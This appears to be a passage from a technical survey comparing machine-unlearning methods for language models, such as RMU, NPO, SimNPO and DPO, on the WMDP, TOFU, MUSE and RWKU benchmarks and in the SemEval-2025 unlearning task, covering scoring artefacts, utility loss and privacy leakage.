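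RMU's own damage was concentrated in subjects close to the knowledge it targeted. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1 to 63.2 percent, but its accuracy on virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent and on computer security from 65 to 45 percent. Yi-34B's accuracy on computer security fell even more, from 84 to 46 percent. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8 percent.

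Li and colleagues also tested whether the effect extended beyond the published questions, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on WMDP both before and after unlearning.

An earlier version of the paper used CUT, which steered activations towards those of a novice. Further tests showed that the direction did not matter. Making the activations on hazardous text much larger was enough to stop later layers from processing them, so RMU, the later method, uses a random direction. RMU therefore interferes with how the model processes text on a topic, and its loss does not train the model to match one that never learned the topic.

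### Twelve methods, tested with letters and with written answers

Fan and colleagues ran their twelve methods on Llama-3 8B Instruct, using WMDP's biology papers as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. Unlearning lasted 125 steps with four texts in each. They measured both forgetting and utility in two ways:

| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (lower is better) | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Entailment score on the same questions |
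| Utility (higher is better) | MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA | IFEval and GSM8K |

MathQA and GSM8K both contain math word problems, but GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The entailment score here requires the model's answer to imply the true one.

In the written test of forgetting, each prompt includes the four answer options and starts with two examples of the required format, such as "C. tiger", so that the model will restrict itself to those options. The model still has to write the answer, which it cannot do if it no longer produces coherent text.

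The methods did not all get the same tuning or training data. Fan and colleagues searched learning rates, retain weights and $\beta$ for NPO and SimNPO, but took the configurations for RMU and several others from an earlier study. Refusal methods need questions to refuse, but WMDP's forget set consists of plain documents, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* leaves DPO and "I don't know" training out of its WMDP comparison. Fan and colleagues included refusal methods by having GPT-4o rewrite the forget set's papers as questions and answers, which also made these methods' training data more like the test. NPO+IRM has a different advantage because it trains on GSM8K problems, and GSM8K is one of the utility tests.

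The methods that push outputs away from the original generally did best on both measures of forgetting. NPO and RMU had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28 and 27 percent, but very different entailment scores.

The utility results explain much of NPO's apparent success. Fan and colleagues describe NPO as similar to RMU on multiple-choice utility and much worse on IFEval and GSM8K. The multiple-choice similarity holds only for the combined score. In their appendix, NPO scores 46 percent on MMLU and RMU scores 60 percent, a large gap for this benchmark. If the two methods did equally well on TruthfulQA and MathQA, averaging the three tests would shrink the 14-point difference to less than 5. TAR, which modifies RMU to resist retraining, also lost much more than RMU on the written tasks.

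### Why a wrong letter may be gibberish

One question in the appendix is about a risk of obtaining virus particles during the synthesis of an RNA virus genome. The original model chose the correct answer, B. The NPO and RMU models chose D, so a multiple-choice test would count both as having forgotten. In their written answers, the NPO model repeated the fragment "@nate" and the RMU model produced English words with no clear meaning.

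The standard scoring method compares the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if the model would never write any of them. Suppose a model gives a junk token a probability of 0.999 and the four letters 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00002 and 0.00003. The test records D as its answer. A person who did not know the answer would still understand the question and could guess in plain English.

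Fan and colleagues found that this is roughly what happens with NPO. The NPO model gave the four answer letters nearly equal scores, all close to zero, and gave meaningless tokens far higher scores. RMU kept the letters' scores in about their usual range but changed their order. Both models therefore do badly on the test, though for different reasons, and neither behaves like someone who has never studied virology.

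NPO's broken text follows from a loss that does not name a replacement for the forget tokens. Let $z_v$ be the model's score for token $v$ before softmax. If $y$ is the true next token, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-p_y & \text{if } v = y,\\ -p_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each step against this gradient lowers the score of the true token and raises the others in proportion to their probability. At first, sensible alternatives gain most. But most of these are ordinary words that appear elsewhere in the forget set's biology papers, where training lowers their scores too. A fragment like "@nate" probably never appears in a biology paper, so nothing lowers its score and it can become the most likely token. NPO takes smaller steps as it succeeds, but they point in the same direction for each example.

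The damage can then spread to other subjects, because the same parameters also produce text on them. The retain set, Wikitext, offers limited protection. It is encyclopaedia prose with few instructions or mathematics problems, which may be why scores on IFEval and GSM8K fell most.

Anyone reporting WMDP accuracy can easily check for this. The total probability on the four answer letters shows how likely the model was to give one of them at all, and a count of how often it chose each letter shows whether it always chose the same one.

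### Why refusals look weak on multiple choice

Refusal methods did clearly worse than the other families on multiple-choice tests of forgetting, which is one reason they are less common in work on WMDP. But "I don't know" is not one of the four options, so a model that has learned to refuse in writing may still rank the correct letter first and be scored as retaining the knowledge.

The entailment score counts a refusal as forgetting, since a refusal does not imply the correct answer. The refusal methods' scores varied widely, and DPO did best among them. Earlier work had concluded that DPO had no advantage in utility because its MMLU accuracy was not clearly better than that of the output-based methods. But its IFEval and GSM8K scores were comparable to the original model's. Unlike NPO, DPO trains the model towards a fluent answer.

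IDK+AP also trains the model to refuse, but lost much more utility than DPO. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its loss on the refusals, which keeps raising their probability, whereas DPO only raises it relative to that of the old answer. When they tested this explanation by running DPO for a few epochs before IDK+AP, the model forgot effectively and kept more utility.

A reliable refusal is enough to withhold information from outsiders who see only the model's written replies. But if they can read the token probabilities or change the weights, a model that still ranks the correct answer letter highest shows evidence of retaining the knowledge. Fan and colleagues also tested attacks and further training, and the ranking of the method families changed with the attack.

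### The joint order and the averages behind it

For each method, Fan and colleagues averaged the two forgetting scores and the two utility scores, then plotted one average against the other. They conclude that representation methods generally do best, followed by refusal methods and then output-based methods, though this ranking doesn't imply that every representation method beats every refusal method. The best methods in the three families were RMU, DPO and SimNPO, respectively.

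The ranking depends on how much weight utility gets. Output-based methods came last overall because they reduced utility so much, but they led on forgetting and would rank first for an evaluator who cared only about withholding answers. RMU's lead over NPO depends less on this weighting, at least on the published multiple-choice figures, where RMU is ahead on both WMDP and MMLU.

Equal weights within each average matter as well. Take three hypothetical models:

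| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Entailment score | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among the options, in fluent text | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Writes gibberish | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Refuses in writing but still ranks the correct letter first | 0.65 | 0 | 0.325 |

The gibberish model, which has lost its ability to answer, gets a better forgetting score than the guessing model, which is simply ignorant. The refusing model gets the worst score, although it reveals less in writing than the guessing model. If only written answers counted, the refusing model would tie with the gibberish model. Averaging therefore favours output-based methods on forgetting and penalises refusal methods, so DPO ranks above SimNPO despite the formula. On utility, equal weights have the opposite effect because they give half of the score to written tasks, on which NPO does worst.

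### Comparisons from 2026

Three later papers allow a partial check of this order on Zephyr-7B. Xiao and colleagues tried to match the methods on how much they forgot before comparing their MMLU accuracy. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared methods on cybersecurity, and *CALIBURN* (2026) reports SimNPO's results after one and two epochs. Each cell shows accuracy on WMDP, then on MMLU, in percent.

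| Comparison | Domain | RMU | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Biology | 28.0 / 50.1 | 30.5 / 38.2 | 26.1 / 26.7 |
| The same, with SAGO | Biology | – | 30.0 / 56.0 | 28.2 / 57.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Cybersecurity | 27.7 / 57.8 | 31.8 / 46.8 | 31.4 / 51.4 |
| The same, with SAGO | Cybersecurity | – | 29.6 / 58.5 | 29.1 / 58.3 |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | Cybersecurity | 28.2 / 57.1 | 33.1 / 53.1 | 28.9 / 52.6 |
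| *CALIBURN*, SimNPO for one epoch | Cybersecurity | 28.2 / 57.1 | – | 34.2 / 54.3 |
| *CALIBURN*, SimNPO for two epochs | Cybersecurity | 28.2 / 57.1 | – | 25.5 / 28.8 |

With their ordinary losses, NPO and SimNPO always keep less MMLU accuracy than RMU, and in most cases they also forget less. This supports Fan and colleagues' ranking of RMU above both, but counting rows overstates the support, because the RMU figures in the last three match the 2024 result. SimNPO is also very sensitive to when training stops. On cybersecurity, one more epoch lowered its MMLU accuracy by 25 points. On biology, one more epoch lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.1 to 27.1 percent and MMLU from 56.1 to 47.4.

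Combining the two gradients with SAGO nearly closes the gap or reverses it. It raises SimNPO's MMLU score on biology by 31 points but reduces forgetting by two points. Output-based methods therefore seem to rank low in large part because they usually add the two losses together. However, these scores are all from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether SAGO also repairs the written answers.

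*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) seems to contradict the order, but its NPO and RMU models had collapsed. Both score 24.7 percent on WMDP biology and about 23 percent on MMLU, down from 57.7, so RMU has no lead. On cybersecurity, RMU and gradient ascent have identical scores to four digits on WMDP, on MMLU and on the MMLU subjects closest to the target, most likely because both models answered every question with the same letter. NPO and gradient ascent ran with OpenUnlearning's default settings and RMU with its original protocol, so the result mainly shows that those settings did not suit the model.

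The WMDP++ results above are harder to dismiss. They fit the family order for biology on Zephyr-7B, where RMU kept the most MMLU accuracy, followed by the refusal method ELM and then NPO. On Llama-3-8B, however, RMU came last of the three, with 40 percent on MMLU. Fan and colleagues' RMU model, built on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, scored 60 percent on MMLU with nearly the same WMDP accuracy. Differences in how researchers apply RMU can thus be larger than differences between families. Fewer independent studies have tested DPO's high rank, because few WMDP comparisons include it.

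RMU's effect also depends on its forget texts. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using several alternatives to the official papers as forget texts. With synthetic texts built from keywords, biology accuracy was 70.4 percent, 1 percent below the original model's, while cybersecurity accuracy fell by 19 percent to 38.2 percent.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for differences that accuracy cannot show. For a set of texts $C$, they average the squared gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to each parameter,

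$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to that parameter. They then compute how much the whole set of sensitivities changed during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. A selective method should change it more on the forget texts than on harmless texts from the same field.

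They tested twelve methods, a different set from Fan and colleagues' twelve. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU was the only method they classed as partly localised, with a change of 7.05 percent on the forget texts, 6.04 on neighbouring texts and 0.24 on general text. The first two figures have overlapping margins of error, so they are weak evidence that RMU separates hazardous biology from the rest of biology. The small change on general text is much stronger evidence that RMU leaves unrelated text alone. Three other methods hardly changed the model.

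RMU left perplexity unchanged on general text but raised it about a hundredfold on neighbouring texts and ten-thousandfold on the forget texts. A model that had never read a virology paper could still predict the ordinary English in one, so an increase this large means RMU, like NPO, has disrupted the model's handling of the language as well as its knowledge of the facts.

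## Results on private and copyrighted text, and rankings that reverse between tasks

RMU's lead on hazardous knowledge does not carry over to TOFU and MUSE, the main benchmarks for private and copyrighted text. Rankings there change with the task, and even between the two halves of MUSE. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, SimNPO ranked first of six methods on the Harry Potter books and last on BBC news.

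### The first TOFU results

Maini and colleagues compared gradient ascent, GradDiff, the KL variant and "I don't know" training on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, running each method for five epochs at the same learning rate. None produced a usable model that passed the forget-quality test, which requires a p-value above 0.05.

On the 1 percent task, the models kept their utility but clearly had not forgotten. The p-values stayed below 0.001 for Phi and never rose above 0.01 for Llama. These were large failures, since a test with only 40 questions has little power to detect small ones. At that sample size, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 0.44 between the two cumulative distributions. Doubling the number of epochs for Phi did not help.

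On the 5 percent task, several models reached high forget quality, but only after losing much of their utility. On the 10 percent task, every method severely damaged the model. Some models wrote gibberish after two epochs. The damage was worst on material closest to what was being forgotten. As GradDiff removed 5 percent of the invented authors from Llama, ROUGE fell sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

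*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found the same problem in a later set of baselines. On the 5 and 10 percent tasks, the baselines' ROUGE scores on the forget set were far below the retrained model's because most of their answers were nonsense. The paper's method, ULD, trains a helper model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts its logits from the original model's. ULD reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1 percent task.

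### The first MUSE results

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on both halves of MUSE. Each cell below gives the News score, then the Books score. In their privacy score, negative values mean under-unlearning and positive values mean over-unlearning. This reverses the sign convention explained earlier because their attack score runs in the opposite direction.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget texts | Facts from forget texts | Privacy leakage (0 is best) | Facts from retain texts |
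|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 / 99.8 | 63.9 / 59.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.2 / 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 14.3 | 33.1 / 28.9 | 0 / 0 | 55.0 / 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.2 / −25.0 | 0 / 0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 / 0 | 31.0 / 0 | 108.1 / −26.5 | 27.3 / 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 27.4 / 16.0 | 50.2 / 21.9 | −96.1 / −40.2 | 44.8 / 37.2 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 24.4 / −24.3 | 0 / 0 |
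| NPO with training loss | 1.2 / 0 | 54.6 / 0 | 105.8 / −30.8 | 40.5 / 22.8 |
| NPO with KL | 26.9 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 25.0 | −95.8 / −43.5 | 45.4 / 44.6 |
| Task vector | 57.2 / 99.7 | 66.2 / 52.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.8 / 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 / 18.0 | 21.2 / 55.7 | 109.6 / 56.5 | 28.3 / 63.6 |

Without a retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO destroyed the model on both tasks. Gradient ascent on News has the only privacy score near zero, but only because the model can no longer predict any text, so it predicts the forget articles as badly as unseen ones.

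A model can stop reproducing a text but retain knowledge of its facts. On News, NPO with the training loss almost stopped the model from reproducing articles but left it with more knowledge of their facts than the retrained model had. Similarly, on Books, Who's Harry Potter brought copying close to the retrained model's level and preserved most of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. On News, it removed about half of that knowledge.

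The stopping rule makes it hard to rank the methods by these numbers. Lee and colleagues stopped each gradient ascent or NPO run at the first epoch where its retain score fell below the retrained model's, or at epoch 10 if it never did. On News, a drop of 0.3 points from the original model was enough to end a run. On Books, the original model already scored below the retrained one, so the rule as stated ends a run after one epoch unless unlearning raises the retain score by eight points. All these runs also used the same learning rate.

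They then varied the size of the News forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, using gradient ascent, NPO and their regularised versions. Utility fell as the forget set grew. It also fell when they split the 3.3 million tokens into four requests and processed them one after another, as a developer would have to if people asked for deletion at different times. A larger forget set means more training steps per epoch, so the size test does not separate the effect of more text from that of longer training.

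*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* repeated the test of four successive requests with a newer method, SimNPO. The model lost 37 percent of its retained knowledge over the sequence. Adding the paper's CLReg term, which pushes the internal representations of forget texts away from those of retain texts, reduced the loss to 3 percent, but forgetting grew weaker with later requests.

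### SimNPO from first to last

The same paper compares six existing methods more consistently, with all of them tuned and run in one codebase. For each measure of forgetting, it computes how far the model moved from the original model's value towards the retrained model's, capped at 1. The score below is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. PDU, the only method not introduced earlier, treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. TOFU here means the 10 percent task or a similar one on Llama 3 models, and MUSE uses Llama-2-7B.

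| Method | TOFU, 3B model | TOFU, 8B model | MUSE Books | MUSE News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.713 | 0.774 | 0.740 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.689 | 0.506 |
| NPO | 0.686 | 0.742 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| GradDiff | 0.684 | 0.665 | 0.411 | 0.476 |
| PDU | 0.646 | 0.702 | 0.616 | 0.479 |
| UNDIAL | 0.617 | 0.701 | 0.361 | 0.507 |

SimNPO seems to have ranked last on News because it unlearned too little. Of the six methods, it forgot the least and preserved the most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. All methods ran for ten epochs at a fixed learning rate, so a stronger SimNPO run might have ranked higher. The gap between first and last place is also only 0.065 on News, compared with 0.379 on Books.

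### Seven methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

Yang and colleagues ran seven methods on all three benchmarks with the same code, and six of them have appeared above. The seventh, BS-T, from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, lowers the probability of the forget answer and of the alternative tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. This counters the tendency of other methods to shift probability onto rewordings of the same answer.

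The table shows the tuned methods without weight mixing. The two TOFU columns are for the 10 percent task with Llama-3.1-8B, and both use a scale from 0 to 10. The overall score is the root mean square of forgetting and retention. The other cells show the forget score, where lower is better, followed by the retained score. For WMDP, these are accuracy on the hazardous questions and accuracy on MMLU. For MUSE, the forget score is the root mean square of verbatim recall and factual knowledge.

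| Method | TOFU overall | TOFU written answers | WMDP | MUSE Books | MUSE News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.27 | 6.14 | 52.8 / 58.5 | 81.6 / 67.0 | 60.7 / 54.3 |
| BS-T | 8.06 | 7.31 | 26.6 / 52.6 | 0 / 46.5 | 24.8 / 43.9 |
| LUNAR | 7.26 | 7.12 | 27.0 / 50.2 | 11.7 / 43.5 | 22.2 / 35.8 |
| SimNPO | 7.12 | 3.51 | 29.0 / 50.5 | 15.6 / 42.0 | 30.5 / 36.6 |
| WGA | 7.11 | 0.68 | 27.7 / 51.0 | 0 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 30.3 |
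| SatImp | 6.87 | 3.27 | 27.6 / 51.5 | 0 / 45.8 | 25.9 / 35.2 |
| NPO | 6.62 | 1.01 | 28.6 / 50.1 | 11.7 / 37.4 | 29.4 / 34.8 |
| GradDiff | 6.23 | 0.39 | 27.0 / 44.4 | 0 / 28.6 | 22.6 / 28.3 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable. BS-T retains the most on every task where the table shows retention, and no other method beats it on both forgetting and retention on any task. It also has the highest overall TOFU score on all six models tested. GradDiff always retains the least, though it often forgets a great deal. SimNPO consistently retains slightly more than NPO and forgets slightly less.

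The methods in the middle of the ranking change places between tasks. SatImp beats LUNAR on both scores on Books but loses to it on both on News. SimNPO is ahead of SatImp on TOFU, but SatImp does better on both scores on WMDP and Books. On News, WGA removes almost all of the targeted content, but it also loses more of the knowledge it should keep than any other method except GradDiff.

Ranking the methods on WMDP and MUSE by retained score minus forget score gives a rough measure of how well the tasks agree. The rank correlation between TOFU and each of the other tasks is between 0.5 and 0.7, but with only seven methods, a correlation below about 0.79 could be chance. WMDP, Books and News agree better with one another, at about 0.76 to 0.88. TOFU differs from them in model and scoring formula as well as content, so its lower agreement does not show that forgetting invented authors is a special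 kind of problem.

Tuning may also contribute, because Yang and colleagues carried each method's best TOFU settings over to the other benchmarks with only five more runs. This procedure disadvantages methods whose best settings change between tasks.

The rankings of some of these methods reverse more sharply on RWKU, the benchmark on famous people. In Yüce and colleagues' results above, GradDiff was far behind SimNPO on TOFU, but its best run on RWKU beat SimNPO's. But in Xiao and colleagues' experiments on RWKU, SimNPO forgot slightly more than GradDiff and scored nearly three times as high on questions about related people. The two studies used different models and tuning, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better even on RWKU alone.

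### Where the knowledge came from

TOFU and MUSE test the forgetting of knowledge that the model learned in a few recent passes over known texts. Most TOFU test questions are also in the forget set, so a method can do well by making particular answers unlikely. On WMDP, a method trains on papers and has to lower accuracy on questions it never saw, which should favour methods that disrupt a whole topic.

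The positions of RMU and NPO fit this explanation, but tuning could also explain their reversal without any difference between the two kinds of knowledge. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, NPO scores higher than RMU on TOFU with the 8B model (0.742 to 0.704) but lower on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (0.551 to 0.677). The RMU figure for WMDP comes from the model that RMU's developers tuned for that benchmark, and RMU also overtakes NPO on TOFU after a longer search.

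### Short answers and long passages

NPO's gradient weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, which falls faster for longer texts. If $\beta = 0.1$ and every token has become 10 percent less likely, the weight is 0.69 for a 60-token text, 0.17 for a 223-token text and practically zero for a 2,000-token passage. NPO therefore slows down much earlier on articles and books than on short answers, unless $\beta$ is lowered. SimNPO avoids this effect by dividing by the number of tokens, which may be why it removed so much more of the Harry Potter text than NPO did.

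Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, ran the same methods on texts of these two lengths, TOFU's question-answer pairs (60 tokens on average) and abstracts of scientific papers (223 tokens). They scored each model by how closely its ROUGE matched the retrained model's:

$$\text{Score} = \prod_{s}\big(1 - |\text{ROUGE}_s(\theta_u) - \text{ROUGE}_s(\theta_r)|\big),$$

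where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ the retrained one, and $s$ runs over the forget, retain and test sets. The abstracts have no test set, so only the order of methods can be compared between the two tasks. DareU is the paper's own method. It uses reinforcement learning to make the model's answers hard to trace to the owner of the forget data.

| Method | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | Abstracts, Llama-2-7B | TOFU, Qwen3-8B | Abstracts, Qwen3-8B |
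|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| DareU | 0.816 | 0.622 | 0.797 | 0.660 |
| GradDiff | 0.614 | 0.532 | 0.406 | 0.558 |
| Training on the retain set only | 0.563 | 0.482 | 0.702 | 0.530 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.548 | – | 0.668 | – |
| NPO | 0.239 | 0.528 | 0.638 | 0.506 |
| SCRUB | 0.219 | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.465 |

NPO's results with Llama fit the calculation. It pushed ROUGE on TOFU's forget set below the retrained model's score (0.29 against 0.38) but left ROUGE on the abstracts far above the retrained model's (0.52 against 0.17). With Qwen, NPO forgot more on the abstracts than on TOFU, so length is only part of the explanation. Changing the model reorders the methods about as much as changing the text. SCRUB ranks second of the five methods in the table on TOFU with Qwen, but last on the abstracts and last on TOFU with Llama. Some of this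 reordering is noise, since SCRUB's score on TOFU with Llama had a standard deviation of 0.265 over three runs, which is larger than the score itself.

The comparison on abstracts leaves out refusal training because the task is to continue a text, so there is no question to refuse. The same problem would arise with a news article or a novel.

### What the retain set protects

In MUSE News, the forget and retain sets are random samples from the same collection of BBC articles, so damaging the model's ability to write such articles immediately raises the retain loss. In MUSE Books, the retain set is a wiki, so the model can lose the ability to continue a novel with a much smaller increase in the retain loss.

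Yang and colleagues' results fit this account. Four of their seven methods brought the forget score to exactly zero on Books, and none did on News. GradDiff also reached zero on Books but not on News in the original MUSE results. The two tasks use different base models, so the retain set may not be the only cause of the difference.

Researchers have not agreed on a rule for choosing a retain set. Maini and colleagues expect text close to the forget set to work best, because unlearning damages related knowledge most. Li and colleagues found the opposite for CUT on WMDP, where training on similar text retaught the model what it had unlearned. A method's ranking may therefore depend on which kind of retain set is used.

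### Matching the retrained model or forgetting the most

The same models can rank in reverse order depending on whether the goal is the lowest forget score or the score closest to a retrained model's. Lee and colleagues' retrained models have a combined forget score of 22.8 on Books and 27.6 on News by the formula that Yang and colleagues use. On Books, SimNPO is the worst of the seven methods if the goal is the lowest score, but the best if the goal is to match the retrained model, at 7.2 points away, and the four methods that reached zero become the worst. On News, switching to the matching goal moves WGA from first place to last, and SatImp and NPO are closest to the retrained model, both within two points.

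"I don't know" training shows the same conflict. On TOFU with Llama, the model trained this way had a ROUGE score of 0.03 on the forget set, compared with 0.38 for the retrained model. Someone who wants a fact withheld would count the low score as success, but Lu and colleagues count it against the method, partly because outsiders can infer from a fixed refusal whose data the developer removed.

### Privacy leakage

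Privacy scores are even less stable than scores for forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, GradDiff has the best leakage score of the six methods on TOFU with the 3B model, at −2. With the 8B model its score is 51, which means over-unlearning, and on Books it is −60, the worst of the six. On News it scored −88, while the GradDiff model of Lee and colleagues scored 108, so one method can fail in opposite directions on the same dataset, depending on how strongly someone applies it.

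Membership inference can also be useless as a test of unlearning. In the TOFU experiments of Lu and colleagues, the attack had an AUC of 0.997 even on the model retrained without the forget set. The forget questions probably differed so much from the unseen ones that the attack could separate them by content.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks under common conditions, because papers that propose a new attack usually test it in settings that suit it. Its numerical tables cover image classifiers retrained without the removed images. Retraining is exact unlearning, so the privacy leakage score used above would be zero, but an attacker who could query the model both before and after removal could still often tell which images had been removed.

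The best attack depended on the data. One attack that used only the model's predicted labels identified removed images with 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, but 68 percent on CelebA, a set of faces. Guessing would give 50 percent. An attack that used the model's full output probabilities reached 61 percent on CIFAR-10 and 66 percent on CelebA. Among attacks that reconstructed the removed images from the model's weights, one had half the error of another on chest X-rays but nearly twice its error on faces.

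Removal also affected people who had not requested it. After Qian and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images and retrained the model, many of the remaining images became easier to identify as training data.

In tests of language models on WMDP and RWKU, attacks recovered some of the knowledge that gradient ascent, NPO and RMU were meant to remove. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, further training generally recovered more than quantization, and training on part of the forget set usually recovered more than training on other text. On RWKU with Llama-3-8B, prompts optimised by an algorithm recovered more than fixed ones. A leakage score therefore applies to a particular combination of method, model, dataset and attack, and a low score under one attack is weak evidence that the method will resist another.

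### What carries over to another task

A method's collapse on one task predicts its results on other tasks better than its success does. Gradient ascent without a retain loss ruined models on TOFU, Books and News, so a method that destroys utility on a small benchmark is a poor candidate for a larger job. A large lead on several tasks in one codebase, like BS-T's, is a reason to include a method in a new comparison, but not to skip the comparison. A lead of a few points on one task does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

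TOFU is a reasonable guide for unlearning facts about a private person who appears in a few known documents, since Maini and colleagues built it for that case. It is a weak guide for someone famous, whose facts appear many times in the pretraining data. RWKU is closer to this second case, but its rankings are less settled.

For copyrighted text, the more useful half of MUSE is the one whose retain set resembles what the developer has to protect. News resembles a newspaper's request to remove its articles from a model that must still write news, while Books resembles the removal of a novel from a model that must keep general knowledge about it. The verbatim score is relevant if the complaint is about copying, and the factual score also matters if the owner wants the content gone. WMDP accuracy is not a guide to either score, because a model can fail a multiple-choice test and still recite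 a passage, or the reverse.

Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They treat suppressing a response and removing a record's influence as different outcomes that need different evidence. A developer whose request doesn't resemble any benchmark can build a small test, with forget and retain texts of the right length and similarity, and retune the leading methods on it. In every case, the developer needs to measure privacy leakage again on the final model.

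## The SemEval-2025 shared task

In most comparisons so far, the group that ran the experiment tuned every method and often had its own method in the ranking. In 2025, an unlearning task at SemEval, a yearly series of language processing competitions, changed both conditions. Each team tuned only its own method, and the organisers ran everyone's code on texts that no team had seen.

### What the teams had to do

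The organisers, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe a contest built on the LUME benchmark, which has 1,387 short documents of three kinds:

- 393 stories written by a language model;
- 405 biographies of invented people, with birthdays, Social Security numbers, phone numbers, and email and home addresses;
- 589 real biographies from Wikipedia.

About half of the documents of each kind are in the forget set and half are in the retain set. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of the open model OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, until both had memorised the documents.

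In September 2024 the organisers released the two models and part of each set. Teams submitted code instead of finished models because an unlearning method needs access to the texts it removes. If the organisers had released the hidden texts, a team could have trained a fresh OLMo on the retain set alone and scored well without unlearning anything. The organisers ran each program for up to one hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Each team could submit up to five programs and only the best counted, which still allowed a little selection on the test.

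Teams reported different sizes for the hidden set. The winners described it as close in size to their 2,248 training examples, while another team put it at about twice the size of the public data. LUME has 4,394 examples, of which 2,780 were public, leaving 1,614. A larger set means more training steps per epoch.

### The scoring rule

For each kind of document, one test asks the model to continue a text, scored by ROUGE-L, and another asks a question, scored by exact match. Both tests cover the forget set and the retain set, which makes twelve scores. The organisers subtract the six forget scores from 1, so that higher is always better, and take the harmonic mean of all twelve:

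$$T = \frac{12}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} 1/s_i}.$$

The privacy score comes from a membership inference attack that compares forgotten Wikipedia biographies with similar ones outside the training data:

$$P = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|.$$

The third part, $U$, is accuracy on MMLU. The final score is the average, $(T+P+U)/3$. Entries on the 7B model also needed MMLU accuracy above 0.371, 75 percent of the original model's 0.494. The 1B model had no minimum because its accuracy was already close to chance before unlearning.

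The winning team, AILS-NTUA from the National Technical University of Athens, had these twelve scores on the 7B model:

| Test | Stories | Invented people | Wikipedia biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, continuing the text | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.979 |
| Forget set, questions | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Retain set, continuing the text | 0.493 | 0.995 | 0.556 |
| Retain set, questions | 0.758 | 0.990 | 0.844 |

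The reciprocals add up to 14.51, so $T = 12/14.51 = 0.827$. With a privacy score of 0.847 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.443,

$$\frac{0.827 + 0.847 + 0.443}{3} = 0.706.$$

(The same calculation suggests that the organisers' breakdown swaps the rows for the teams in second and third place. Each row gives the other team's published $T$.)

### Results

The table gives the 7B results for the top five teams, one disqualified team and three of the organisers' baselines. The row for the original model follows from the rule, because a model that has memorised everything scores zero on both $T$ and privacy.

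| Entry | $T$ | Privacy | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (below the floor) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
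| GradDiff | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| NPO without a retain loss | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.165 |

Ramakrishna and colleagues report more than 100 submissions, from 26 teams according to the abstract of their published paper and 24 according to its text. Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues (2025) report in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that 14 teams had a valid entry on the 7B model and 24 on the 1B model. The difference of ten roughly indicates how many fell below the MMLU floor, though an entry could also fail because its program crashed or ran too long. The lowest valid score on the 7B model was 0.154, slightly worse than the unchanged model's score.

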